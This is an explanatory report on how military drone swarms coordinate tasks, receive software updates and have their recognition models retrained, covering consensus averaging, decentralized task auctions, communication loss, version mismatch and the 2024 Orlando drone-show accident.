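Here xᵢ(t) is drone i's value at step t, the sum is over its neighbours j, and ε is a small fraction that the engineers choose beforehand. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) sets out the theory behind this rule.

Suppose three drones are in a row, where A and C can each communicate with B but not with each other. A starts at 40 metres, B at 100 and C at 130, and ε is one third. After one step they are at 60, 90 and 120 metres. After two they are at 70, 90 and 110, and they keep moving closer to 90, the average of the starting heights. C's starting height affects A through B, although A never receives a message from C.

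This works under three conditions. First, the links must join the whole group, directly or through other drones. If the group splits, each part settles on its own average. Second, the fraction ε must be small enough. Keeping it below one divided by the largest number of neighbours that any drone has is safe, which in this row means below one half. Each new height is then a weighted average of old heights, so no drone can overshoot. If two drones used ε = 1, they would swap heights at every step, for ever. Third, to reach the true average, the links must work equally in both directions, so that each exchange raises one drone by as much as it lowers the other.

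A three-page note, *On graph theoretic results underlying the analysis of consensus in multi-agent systems*, corrects what it calls "a pretty serious mistake" and some inaccuracies in the 2007 paper. The two-way case above is simple enough to check by hand. Lecture slides by Morbidi confirm that a group needs the same kind of network whether it adjusts in steps or continuously. In practice, links come and go, and messages arrive late. Olfati-Saber and Murray, in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, analysed changing links and delays separately, but a jammed swarm is likely to have both at once.

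A single drone that does not follow the rule can change the result for the whole group. If C stays at 130 metres and still sends out its height, A and B will climb to 130. Designers can use this on purpose to make C a leader, but an update can also leave C's height fixed by accident. If A stayed at 40 metres and C at 130, B would end up at 85 and the three would never reach the same height.

The same rule can keep drones in formation. Engineers subtract the spacing they want from each difference in position, so the drones settle at fixed distances from one another instead of converging on one point.

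### A task auction, step by step

Many designs assign tasks, such as searching a sector, through an auction without money. A bid is a score for how well a particular drone could do a particular task, given things like distance, battery and camera. Averaging can't divide up a search because the average of two sector numbers may not match any sector.

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, published two auctions that need no auctioneer. In the simpler one, each drone takes one task. In the consensus-based bundle algorithm, each drone builds an ordered list, or bundle, of several. The bundle algorithm works like this:

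1. Each drone scores the open sectors and adds the one that would contribute most to its list, as long as its bid beats the highest bid it has on record for that sector. It repeats this, taking account of the sectors already on the list, until the list is full.
2. It sends its neighbours its record of the highest bid for each sector, who made the bid and how recent the information is.
3. If a neighbour's record contains a higher valid bid, the drone copies it and gives up that sector. It also drops every sector that it added afterwards, because it had scored those on the assumption that it would do the lost one too.
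4. The drones go back to the first step until their lists and records stop changing.

The highest bids spread from drone to drone much as the heights did in the averaging example, except that each drone keeps the largest number instead of moving towards an average.

Three drones and three sectors are enough to see both the strength of this method and its weakness. Let the scores be:

| Drone | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 |
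|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Each drone may take one sector. All three first bid on sector 1, and A wins it with a score of 9. B and C then bid on sector 2, where C's 6 beats B's 4. That leaves B with sector 3 for a score of 2, which brings the total to 17.

The best assignment gives sector 2 to A, sector 1 to B and sector 3 to C, for a total of 20. Compared with the auction's result, A loses two points and C loses one, but B gains six. A central planner with the whole table would find this assignment, but the auction misses it because A's bid of 9 contains no information about how badly B will do elsewhere.

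Under the right conditions, the bundle algorithm guarantees at least half of the best possible total, which here means at least 10. When each drone takes one sector, accepting the highest remaining bid rules out at most two pairings from the best assignment, one with the same drone and one with the same sector. Neither can score higher than the accepted bid, so the auction loses at most half of the best total. The loss can be close to half. If drone A scores 10 and 9 on two sectors and drone B scores 9 and 0, the auction gives A the first sector and B the second, for a total of 10, although the opposite assignment would give 18.

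The guarantee holds only if adding a sector to a drone's list never makes another sector worth more to it. This is often reasonable, because flying to more places usually uses up battery and time. But a drone might need to photograph both ends of a bridge for either picture to be useful. The messages must also reach the whole group, through other drones if necessary, and all the drones must calculate their scores by a common standard.

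Choi and colleagues show that the drones can still settle on a conflict-free assignment when their information about the situation differs. But the total of their bids may then be a poor measure of how useful the search will be.

A field update can cause this problem. Suppose new software on C doubles all its scores, so that it bids 14, 12 and 10. C now wins sector 1, A takes sector 2 and B gets sector 3. By the original scores, this assignment is worth 16 instead of 17, yet the auction finishes without an error message. If the update had doubled B's scores instead, the group would by luck have found the best assignment, worth 20. Checking that the auction finishes therefore doesn't show whether an update has changed its results.

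### Where the scores break the rules

Several recent papers deal with tasks that do not satisfy the algorithm's conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) considers cases where the value of one robot's work depends on what another does. For example, two drones might each bid to check the same road junction. Either bid alone would improve the plan, but accepting both would count the benefit twice and could make the plan worse. The paper's method accepts only the best bid across the team, then recalculates. Each accepted bid therefore reflects what it actually adds to the plan, but the method assigns only one task per round.

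Satellites have a related problem. In *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), the observation-scheduling program's scores sometimes break the diminishing-value condition, so the researchers adjust, or "warp", the bids before the auction uses them. This restores the properties that let the satellites agree, but the auction loses some accuracy because it works with altered scores.

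Bidding on one sector at a time can also produce poor routes. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) has robots bid on clusters of neighbouring tasks instead. This method's median result was more than ten percentage points closer to the optimum than that of the 2009 bundle algorithm, and it settled in fewer rounds. All the configurations tested stayed above roughly 90 percent of the optimum. The comparison measured total travel, which clustering helps to reduce. A commander who wants the search finished as soon as possible may prefer to split a cluster among several drones.

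### When messages go missing

With the original scores, suppose a hill blocks B's radio before the auction begins. B has no record of A's bid, so it takes sector 1. A and C hold the auction without B, and A also takes sector 1 while C takes sector 2. Two drones search sector 1 and none searches sector 3. Counting sector 1 once, at A's score of 9, the search is worth 15.

All the drones have followed their rules. If C is allowed to take a second sector, it can search sector 3 after it finishes sector 2. If B comes back into range early enough, it will receive A's higher bid, drop sector 1 and take sector 3. Otherwise, sector 3 will stay unsearched unless someone on the ground notices the gap.

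Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, measured how often this kind of trouble occurs. They compared six methods in 112,500 simulated missions, in which four robots visited ten targets on a 19-by-19 grid. They used 500 layouts and 25 radio conditions, ranging from perfect delivery to heavy loss. Some conditions dropped messages at random, others in bursts or according to the distance between robots.

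A robot removed a target from its list after visiting it or after receiving a report that another robot was there. If the report was lost, a second robot could visit the same target. Across the degraded conditions, the best methods averaged between 1 and 1.5 repeat visits per mission, and the worst averaged 3.4 when set to minimise total travel.

Under degraded communication, an asynchronous version of the bundle auction, in which robots need not wait for one another, had an average longest route of 26.91 steps. This was only about 10 percent longer than the 24.49 steps for the best method, which evolves complete team plans through trial and selection. But a simulated mission ended only after the robots had visited every target, so these figures measure wasted travel, not how often a real group would miss a sector altogether.

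The auction did much worse when it had to settle the whole plan before any robot moved. When every message arrived, it reached a stable plan in 98 of 100 trials. When half of the messages were lost at random, it found a complete plan without conflicts in 35 trials, and only nine of those plans stayed unchanged long enough to count as stable.

Two of the other methods succeeded in all 100 trials. In one of them, each robot calculates the whole team's assignment from shared facts and carries out its own part, so the robots don't need to bid. The test suited this method because every robot started with the correct positions of all the robots and targets. If one robot had wrong information, the assignment it calculated might conflict with the others'.

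A version mismatch, in which drones in a group run different software, could have the same effect. If an update changes how one drone estimates travel cost, that drone may calculate a different team plan from the rest and take a sector that another has already assigned to itself. In an auction, the drones at least exchange bids, which can expose such a conflict. The method that copes best with jamming may therefore depend most on every drone running the same software.

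Which method was faster also depended on the test. For a plan with 50 targets, the bundle auction needed a median of 310 seconds of computing and the calculate-everything method needed 0.15 seconds. During missions, when robots planned only a few visits at a time, the auction was faster, taking 0.26 seconds against 0.96. Lott and Honary ran the programs in Python on a laptop, so the differences between methods are more informative than the exact times.

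### From six drones to five hundred

If every pair of drones in a swarm exchanged separate messages, a larger swarm would soon fill its radio channel. A group of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six drones have 15 pairs, the 25 in Swarmer's largest successful test had 300, and 500 would have 124,750.

Drones can limit the number of links in a swarm by communicating only with nearby members. If each of 500 drones has six neighbours, the swarm has 1,500 links, about one eightieth of the number needed to connect every pair. Olfati-Saber and colleagues give the example of a million nodes with six neighbours each, which can find the average of all their starting values without any node collecting the full list.

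A broadcast can reach several drones at once, so one transmission can serve several links. Drones far enough apart can use the same frequency at the same time, but 500 drones within range of one another must take turns, even if each one ignores most of what it receives.

Local messaging saves radio capacity but takes longer. News of a high bid may have to pass through dozens of drones to cross a large group, and any drone that has not received it may keep planning around an old bid. In the worst case, the bundle algorithm needs roughly one crossing of the network for every task it assigns. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe how replacing some local links with random long-distance ones can greatly speed up agreement. For drones, though, a long-distance link usually requires a stronger signal, which an enemy can detect more easily.

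Engineers can also divide the group into teams. Fifty teams of ten would have 45 possible pairs within each team and 1,225 among the fifty team leaders, for a total of 3,475. But each leader's nine followers then depend on it, so the teams need a way to replace a leader.

A larger swarm doesn't always finish much sooner. When Lott and Honary kept the number of targets at ten and added robots, the last increase in team size shortened the longest route by 13.8 percent on their smallest grid but only 1.5 percent on the largest. The gains levelled off at about four robots on the smallest grid and at nine to fourteen on the largest. A farm search divided into many more strips could use more drones, but a commander needs to know how many separate tasks there are before sending 500.

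### Coordination learned by trial and error

Engineers write the rules of a flock or an auction by hand. In reinforcement learning, they write a scoring system and let a training program find the rules. In a search, for example, a drone might earn one point for each new patch of ground it covers and lose fifty for a collision. Each simulated drone has a neural network, or policy, that chooses an action based on what the drone can observe. After many simulated flights, the training program adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to higher scores more likely.

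Training a group of drones is harder than training one because it may not be clear which drone's action earned the team a point, and each drone's best choice changes as the others learn. A common solution is to train a second network that receives information from the whole group and estimates how well the team will do. This network guides the training, but the drones do not carry it. In flight, each drone runs its own policy using only its own sensors and the messages it receives.

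Zhehui Huang and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported in 2023 that policies trained in simulation could steer real small quadcopters around obstacles and past one another without further training. They simulated groups of up to 32 drones and flew real groups of eight. The drones had to reach set points without colliding, so the experiment is better evidence that drones can learn spacing than that they can learn to divide a search or take over from a lost drone.

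Learning is attractive because it might find useful ways for drones to cooperate that engineers would struggle to write down. For instance, drones could learn when two of them should look at the same place from different sides, a kind of linked task that ordinary auctions handle poorly. Lott and Honary compared only methods that do not learn, so their results do not show whether a trained policy would do better under jamming.

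Engineers give up provable guarantees when they replace the bundle auction with a neural network. Under certain conditions, the auction is proven to finish, avoid conflicts and reach at least half of the best possible total. A neural network usually has only a record of how it performed in the situations its developers tried. A policy trained with eight drones may work with twelve, but its training does not guarantee this. If the policy leaves a sector unsearched, engineers have no faulty rule to correct, as with a recognition model, and retraining it can change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

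One response is to let learned models propose actions and give a fixed set of rules the power to refuse them before they happen, as Grosvenor and colleagues do in GURU. Borghoff and colleagues place a separate safety gate between the coordination software and the autopilot. In their simulations with two aircraft and one ground vehicle, the gate prevented every collision that a forged mission or a compromised control program would have caused. When they relied on the compromised program to obey the safety check, the check prevented no collisions.

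Such a gate can keep two drones ten metres apart, but it cannot check whether the group has searched every sector. The software needs some record of which drone has done what to check this, whether a network or an auction assigned the work.

### CODE and OFFSET

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried to build working versions of these ideas well before the war in Ukraine made small drones prominent. In 2014 it began CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a programme to develop software that would let existing uncrewed aircraft share information and divide a mission among themselves under one commander, even with very little radio capacity.

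In tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in late 2018, up to six real aircraft flew alongside 24 simulated ones. A human commander gave the aircraft goals, and they kept working towards them when the testers restricted communications. The simulated aircraft let DARPA test a bigger group than it could easily fly, but they could not reproduce every problem of a real radio network. In 2019 DARPA began transferring the software to the US Navy's aviation command for further development.

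DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) program aimed to let infantry units in cities direct up to 250 small aircraft and ground robots. Borghoff and colleagues describe its main elements as an open software design, new ways for people to interact with a swarm, and repeated live experiments with mixed groups. The open design let outside teams contribute tactics and tools without building an entire swarm.

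The last major field experiment took place at Fort Campbell, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, in November 2021. Raytheon, one of the main contractors, said that one person had controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones during an OFFSET exercise. That is more than five times as many drones as in Swarmer's largest successful test, but short of DARPA's target of 250. However, a large group controlled by one person may not divide many tasks among its drones, and operating in a military training town is far easier than on a front line with heavy jamming. The section on human control covers the demands of operating so many drones.

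Later work put more emphasis on connecting drones from different makers. Borghoff and colleagues list several examples. Auterion, an American drone software company, has demonstrated its Nemyx software on fixed-wing aircraft and small first-person-view drones from different manufacturers. Anduril sells a version of its Lattice software for coordinating teams of vehicles, and the German company Helsing connects its HX-2 drone to planning software called Altra. In Britain, a government programme compared competing systems and gave the army a set of eight drones for further experiments.

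Borghoff and colleagues found little in the public descriptions of these systems about the exact rules the drones use to coordinate, or about any independent device that could stop a dangerous command. Without knowing those rules, an outsider cannot tell whether losing B's radio would leave sector 3 unsearched, or whether updating C would change which drone goes where.

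## What a field update changes and how it reaches the drones

Doubling one drone's bids, as in the auction above, means changing a few lines of coordination code. Other field updates change a single number or a map, and some replace a whole recognition model.

| What changes | Behaviour that can change | Time to install | Who usually approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission data and maps, such as routes and no-go zones | Where the drones go and which ground they avoid | Seconds to minutes, sometimes during a flight | The unit flying the mission |
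| Settings, such as confidence thresholds, permitted areas and lost-link behaviour | How many objects appear on the map, how far a drone may stray, what it does without a signal | Minutes | The unit, within limits that a headquarters or the maker sets |
| Model weights | Which objects the model labels, and with what score | Minutes per batch of drones, after days or weeks of preparation | A ministry or programme office, with the company that trained the model |
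| Coordination code | Which drone takes which task, how they keep apart, how they react to a loss | Minutes per batch, after days or weeks of preparation | The company that owns the code, with the programme office |
| Battle-management software on servers | What every user sees, which alerts appear, who receives a task | Minutes, for all users at once | The central team that runs the servers |

The times are approximate, and because armed forces rarely publish their approval rules, the last column describes ordinary practice. The quickest changes generally get the least review, even though they often aren't the least dangerous. For example, the threshold change that could have emptied the officer's map in the farmland search would take only a moment.

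Units need the freedom to make quick changes. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes RISE, a swarm system that one team built for DARPA's OFFSET programme. When the team brought it to Fort Campbell, its map of the site lacked the trees. The operator drew no-go zones around them by hand before the mission, and the software planned routes that avoided those zones. The swarm would have been useless if the team had had to wait a week for an office to approve the change.

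### Updates that people approve and systems that go on learning

In every row of the table, people prepare a change and someone approves it. The software then stays the same until the next change. A system with continued learning instead keeps adjusting its own weights or settings based on what it encounters in use, without anyone approving each new version.

A drone that takes over a lost neighbour's strip is not learning in this sense, because the same program would do the same thing again tomorrow. Frequent retraining by engineers is not continuous learning either. *SwarmUpdate* (Geng, Givigi and colleagues, 2025) borrows ideas from lifelong learning, but people still prepare the update. In the paper's hypothetical example, a swarm is patrolling remote mountains when unexpected snow makes its models unreliable. A few drones carry new images back to headquarters, which trains the model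 on them, and an "updater" drone takes the result to the swarm.

RISE did include a small amount of continued learning in its control screen. Operators gave orders by drawing symbols. If a new command had no symbol, the program prompted the operator to draw an example, retrained its symbol recogniser and used the new version straight away. A recognition error was fairly harmless because the operator could see the command on the screen before issuing it.

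A recognition model that learned in flight would be much harder to supervise. Four drones flying over four strips of farmland would record different images, so after an hour the group could have four different models. Nobody could have tested these models before takeoff, because they did not exist yet. If one began to label haystacks as trucks, engineers could restore the old weights but would struggle to identify which part of the flight caused the error.

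### From release to aircraft

Suppose engineers have a new weights file for the drones that search the farmland. A careful delivery has seven steps:

1. Engineers package the file with a version number, a list of the drones it suits and any other software it needs.
2. The office responsible signs the package digitally. Its computer calculates a short fingerprint of the contents and signs it with a secret key. Each drone holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one.
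3. Technicians transfer the package by cable or memory card, or send it by radio. A cable means handling every drone, while radio can reach drones that are already in the field.
4. The drone recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature, its own hardware type and its battery. If anything does not match, it keeps the old version.
5. A few drones receive the update first, and the unit watches how they perform before updating the rest.
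6. After restarting, each drone reports the version that it is running. A record that the ground station sent the file is no substitute for this.
7. The drone keeps the old version in a separate part of its memory, so that it can go back.

The staged release in step 5 is awkward for a swarm. Trying an update on one phone in a hundred leaves the other phones unaffected. But if two of eight drones get new coordination code, the swarm has mixed software, so those two should fly as a separate group until the others get the update.

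A drone can return to its old software version automatically if the new one fails to start. But if a new model starts normally and then fails to detect trucks, a person has to notice the problem and order the return for the whole group. Old versions may also have security flaws, which is a reason to block drones from reinstalling them unless someone with authority allows it.

The RISE team still had to do much of this work in good conditions. It had 274 aircraft and ground robots at Fort Campbell, and one operator eventually controlled 174 of them at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports that every vehicle ran its own release of the code and its own flight-controller firmware, and that both had to be current for the swarm to behave consistently. The team packaged programs in containers with the files they depend on, and used a tool that sends the same instructions to many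 computers. The team could update 50 vehicles in 5 to 15 minutes.

At that rate, updating 174 vehicles in four successive batches would take between 20 minutes and an hour. The team had about an hour to prepare for each mission, in which it also had to place the vehicles and check their communications. Firmware and calibration remained a "pain-point" throughout the programme, and nominally identical vehicles behaved differently. The team was working on a training ground, with engineers present and no enemy jamming the network.

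### Why drones are harder to update than phones

A phone charges overnight with a good connection and can resume a broken download. If it installs an update a week late, it can still receive calls. The manufacturer's server also keeps a fairly good list of which phones exist and what software they run.

Small drones are stored in boxes, switched off, much of the time. Once they are flying, downloading an update uses battery power needed for the search, and the radio link may be weak or jammed. If a drone stops transmitting, the sender can't tell whether it has the update. Crews replace lost drones from stock, so a spare packed last month can join the group without the updates sent since then.

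Geng and colleagues simulated delivering updates within swarms of 20 to 500 drones, half of which needed the new model. The leaders of several smaller groups fly to the updater, receive the file and carry it back to their followers. The sender splits the file into packets and repeats each one until the receiver acknowledges it. In the largest swarm, this method was on average 47.7 percent faster than letting every updated drone rebroadcast the file to its neighbours.

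The model was small, at 2.9 megabytes, and takes about 24 seconds to send once at the simulated radio speed. When three quarters of packets are lost, each needs four attempts on average, so sending the file takes more than a minute and a half. In the swarm of 20, raising the loss rate from zero to 75 percent increased the traffic per drone more than ninefold. Jamming would therefore force a swarm to transmit for longer, which makes it easier to find.

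One remedy is to send only part of the model. When the researchers retrained just the last few layers of the network, the update shrank from 240 packets to 64. With this smaller update, the model correctly sorted 67.6 percent of pictures into five kinds of weather, compared with 72.7 percent with the full one. For snow, the new category that had made the update necessary, accuracy was 62.8 percent with the small update and 72.3 percent with the full one. A unit with a poor link may therefore have to choose between getting a worse model now and waiting until after the mission for a better one.

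The weakest point of the scheme is how it decides that an update is complete. If a follower stops answering, its leader drops it from the list, continues with the others and then reports that its group is up to date. The dropped drone may still be flying nearby with the old model. In the rebroadcasting method that the researchers used for comparison, the swarm counts as finished once no drone has requested a missing packet for two seconds. A jammer could cause the same silence. The simulations tested slow links thoroughly, but no drone timed out in any of them, so they did not test what happens when a drone is lost.

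### Version mismatch

Even a good delivery rate leaves most groups with mixed software. Suppose that each of 20 drones has a 95 percent chance of receiving an update, and that one drone's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that all of them have it is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average, 19 of the 20 drones will have the update. At least one drone will still be running the old version 64 percent of the time, and two or more will be about a quarter of the time.

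If the update is sent again and every drone that missed it has an equally good chance of receiving it, the probability that a given drone misses both transmissions is 0.25 percent, and the chance that all 20 are up to date rises to 95 percent. But the two chances are often not independent, because a drone that missed the first transmission behind a hill will probably still be there for the second. The only reliable remedy is to have each drone report its version, and to treat the version of any drone that doesn't report as unknown.

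The effect of a mismatch on the group depends on what differs between the drones. Mismatched recognition models produce a false pattern on the map. If two drones search the western strips with a threshold of 0.8 and two search the eastern strips with 0.9, trucks may appear only in the western strips, and the officer would reasonably conclude that the vehicles are in the west.

Drones running different versions of the coordination software can divide tasks badly, as happened in the earlier auction when new software doubled only drone C's scores. If all three drones had received that software, the result would have stayed the same, because doubling every score doesn't change their order. Engineers who tested the update on a fully updated group would therefore have found nothing wrong.

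A change in what the bids mean is worse, because the auction still finishes normally but can assign a sector to two drones or to none. Suppose the old software bids a score and the highest number wins, while the new software bids a travel time and the lowest wins. If an old drone bids 9 for a sector and a new one bids 4, each registers a win under its own rule, and both search the sector. If the old drone bids 4 and the new one bids 9, each registers a loss, and neither searches it.

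Even with central planning, a vehicle with outdated scoring could win too much or too little work. In RISE, each vehicle calculated its own bid from its distance to the job, its battery and its condition, and one program on the ground compared the bids and assigned the work. The team chose this arrangement to reduce radio traffic and to keep it clear which vehicle would do what. Because the ground program receives every bid, it is at least well placed to detect a strange one.

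Designers can attach a version number to each bid and have drones accept bids only from compatible versions. An outdated drone then drops out of the auction, but it can still fly a fixed route set by a person. This shrinks the swarm, so a commander who needs all 20 drones in the air may be tempted to switch the check off.

### The Orlando light show

A group of drones can fail badly even when its program has no faults. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the American company Sky Elements launched a holiday show with 500 small quadcopters from a peninsula in Lake Eola, in Orlando, Florida. The quadcopters weighed about a kilogram each and were Uvify IFOs, from the same product line as the 158 quadcopters in the RISE swarm.

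According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, about five drones would not accept the launch data at first. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before showtime. They then restarted the whole fleet. Every system showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed, and the countdown began.

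The drones failed to rise in even layers as planned. As they moved to form their first picture, they changed position and height, collided and began to fall. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery. According to flight data reported in FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the drone had been in the air for less than a minute, had climbed to about 42 metres and was travelling at roughly 72 kilometres an hour in its last recorded moment.

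The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows, lost control of 43 drones but let the others continue. He judged that pausing the show and recovering hundreds of drones in mid-air would put the audience at greater risk. The remaining drones finished the performance and landed normally.

Investigators wrote in the preliminary report that the crew had never sent the file containing the final flight paths, and that the centre of the show was not properly aligned. The final report was released on 15 September 2026, almost 21 months after the accident. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), it concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the place where the drones stood. The centre in the software was about five metres off, so the system assigned drones the wrong flight paths, and some crossed during take-off. WDBO's summary does not mention the unsent file.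 The two explanations may be compatible, but the final report's finding is more authoritative.

Two other errors brought the drones closer to people. The pilot had entered the show's heading about 7 degrees out, which moved the show some 18 metres towards the spectators, as far as a 7-degree error shifts a point 150 metres from the centre. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced the buffer on its geofence, the virtual boundary around the show, from five metres to one, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting. The larger buffer reduced the safety margin, presumably because a drone could stray further before the geofence acted.

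The laptop was a plain case of version mismatch, since it missed a change that the company had made to a safety setting. The drones had a mismatch too. When the crew adjusted the centre of the show, only 498 of the 500 drones received the correction. WDBO does not say whether the other two were the ones the crew removed, so they may have played no part in the collisions. A delivery rate of 498 out of 500 is 99.6 percent, but if each drone independently had that chance of receiving the correction, all 500 would receive it only about 13 percent of the time.

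The green lights seem to have shown whether each drone was ready to fly, but not whether its flight plan matched the ground beneath it. A warning alone might not have saved the show, however. In Melbourne in July 2023, another light-show operator lost more than 400 of 500 drones, even though the pilot's screen showed errors shortly after launch. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) stresses effective checklists and crews who know what information their system can provide.

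Sky Elements had no formal procedure for a second person to check the important settings before launch. FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reported in January 2025 that the Federal Aviation Administration suspended the company's permission to fly drone shows after the accident. The company now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, an independent check of the show's parameters and locked flight settings.

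Much of this applies to military groups. A crew that has just fixed a network fault and has minutes left before launch is especially likely to trust a status screen that shows green, and soldiers work under more pressure than entertainers. A wrong reference point affects every drone that uses it, however reliable the drones are. Military software could also compare the drones' planned starting positions with their measured ones and block the launch if they differ, which needs no new technology.

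The comparison has limits. The Orlando drones followed stored paths, so they were not a swarm. Drones that sensed and avoided their neighbours might have prevented some of the collisions, though they could equally have passed on a bad position to the rest. Military drones also usually fly much further apart than drones in a light show, and seldom fly above spectators.

Investigators in Orlando also knew what the drones were supposed to do, and the operator recovered about 42 of the affected aircraft with their memory cards. Both advantages are rare in war, where a unit may lose a drone and its log together. An investigation that takes 21 months is also of little use to a force that changes its software every week. Locked settings would not suit every unit, since a crew may need to add a no-go zone to keep its drones from hitting trees.

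### Keeping updates secure

Anyone who can issue an update that the drones accept can change how all of them behave. The digital signature is the main protection. Capturing a drone does not let an enemy sign new software, because the drone carries only the public key. The secret key needs much stronger protection, so it is usually kept on equipment with no network connection, and two people must approve each release. A log of who changed what lets a force trace how a bad version reached its drones.

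A signature shows who released a package and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the contents are safe, and large military systems contain software from many suppliers. The US Army ran into this problem with a prototype of its Next Generation Command and Control, a battle-management system that Anduril was developing with Palantir and other companies. An internal Army memo of September 2025 rated the prototype a very high security risk and warned that the Army could not control which users saw which data, see what those users were doing or verify that the software was secure. When the memo became public the following month, Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and the Army described it as part of its process for finding and reducing such risks.

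The memo concerned an early prototype, so it is not evidence about the system's present state. But its complaints matter for updates in particular. An army that can't see what users are doing can't tell who raised a threshold the evening before a search. And if it can't examine a supplier's code, its signature on the next version shows only where the package came from.

Some units at the front keep their drones useful by altering open-source flight code themselves, sometimes overnight. Strict signing would also prevent this if drones accepted only packages from the capital. A force could instead give a brigade workshop its own key, valid only for that brigade's drones and for certain kinds of change, such as radio settings and maps. Units could then still make local repairs, and a mistake or a stolen key in one workshop could not affect the whole fleet.

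## How recognition models are retrained on field data

A recognition model can get worse over time even though its weights stay the same, because the scenes it views change. Engineers call this model decay. Suppose the model in the farmland search was trained on video from a dry summer, when it found 85 of every 100 trucks. In December, snow covers the fields and crews hang white netting over their vehicles. The same model, with the same threshold, now finds 60 of every 100. The officer sees fewer symbols on her map, but she can't tell from the map alone whether the model is missing trucks or some of them have left.

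Snow and netting change how a familiar object looks. A new thermal camera changes every picture, so the recognition model may do worse even on trucks a person would recognise at once. A new type of vehicle has no label, so the model will either miss it or give it the closest existing one.

More of a model's alerts can also be wrong when the mix of objects in an area changes. Suppose the model labels 85 percent of trucks and 2 percent of grain trailers as trucks. In spring, with 100 trucks and 100 trailers in the area, it raises 85 correct alerts and 2 false ones. At harvest, with 100 trucks and 2,000 trailers, it raises 85 correct alerts and 40 false ones. Almost a third of its alerts are now wrong, even though it can tell trucks from trailers as well as before.

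Nick Ksiazek, a US Marine Corps major working on mine-hunting software, told Bloomberg in 2024 that identifying objects on a sandy seabed is different from identifying them on rock or among debris. His colleague Alex Campbell added that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii, and that adversaries keep changing their tactics. In *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, the US Navy asks for adaptive software to deal with degraded recognition. On land, Ukrainian developers were trying to improve recognition of equipment hidden in forests, according to RBC-Ukraine.

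### One turn of the cycle

To update a model for snow, for example, engineers collect new images, select and label some of them, retrain the model, check it, shrink it to run on the drones, release it and monitor its performance.

Drones record more video than their radios can send, so crews copy much of it from memory cards after landing. When a drone crashes into a power line in fog, the crew loses its card, so the collected video will include too little footage shot in fog.

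Armies collect more field data than they can label. Macaulay (2026), in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data into a world-first AI training hub*, cites an estimate by Samuel Bendett, an expert on the Russian military, that Ukraine had gathered about 2 million hours of battlefield video by late 2024. Ukraine's labelled collection now has about 5 million frames. If all of them came from that video, people have labelled about one frame for every 24 minutes of it. Engineers often choose frames in which the model gave a middling confidence score, because correct labels for these tend to improve it most. But a truck that the model missed completely has no score, so they must also choose some frames at random.

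Labelling often takes the most time. A person draws a box around each object and records what it is. At 30 seconds a box, 20,000 boxes take 167 hours, or about two working days for a team of ten, and longer if a second person checks them. Retraining a small model on a good server may take only hours. A force that wants a new model by the end of the week will therefore be tempted to save time by checking less.

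Wrong labels do the most harm when they are consistently wrong in the same way. If labellers confuse trucks and trailers at random, the mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of images, but if they label every tarpaulin as a truck, the model learns to do the same. Missing labels are harder to spot. If engineers built a training set only from objects that people had published after an alert from DELTA's Avengers model, any equipment the model had missed would appear in the set as background, and retraining would teach the model to keep missing it.

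Often nobody learns what an object in a picture was. In the farmland search, a person labeled the shape beside the barn "vehicle, unknown", and by the next morning it might be gone. If engineers leave out such pictures, the model trains mostly on easy examples. If they instead guess by using the model's own label, retraining reinforces its existing mistakes. Ukraine has an unusual amount of confirmed data, since its drones recorded around 820,000 verified strikes in 2025, according to Macaulay. But a video of a hit confirms little about the objects that crews looked at and did not attack.

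Retraining can also make a model worse at tasks it used to do well. Adjusting the weights for snow changes weights that the model relied on in summer, and researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the new model finds 80 percent of trucks in winter pictures, up from 60, but only 70 percent in summer ones, down from 85. On a test with equal numbers of each, its average rises from 72.5 to 75 percent, so the update looks like a success even though the unit will have a worse model when the snow melts than it had the year before. The usual protection is to mix old images with the new ones, which lengthens training and requires someone to have kept the old images. Even then, the updated model may get some cases wrong that the old one got right, a problem covered in the section on testing.

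Engineers test the retrained model on held-out data, images they kept out of training. They need to hold out whole flights because two frames recorded a second apart are almost the same picture. If one is in the training data and the other in the test, the model can pass largely by memorizing images. Flights from the last few days make the best test because they are closest to what the drones will record next.

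The retrained model then has to fit on the drone's processor. Engineers often shrink it by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 10 million weights takes up 40 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and 10 megabytes at 8 bits. The rounding shifts the model's scores slightly, so engineers have to repeat the check with the smaller version. For example, a truck that scored 0.81 on the server might score 0.79 on the drone and fall below a threshold of 0.8.

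After the retrained model's release, someone has to watch for the next decline in its accuracy. People can do this by labeling a few hundred random frames each week, including frames without alerts, and comparing their labels with the model's. Counting alerts isn't enough, because the count also falls when the trucks leave. The labeling is dull and needs the same people who label the training images.

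### Project AMMO

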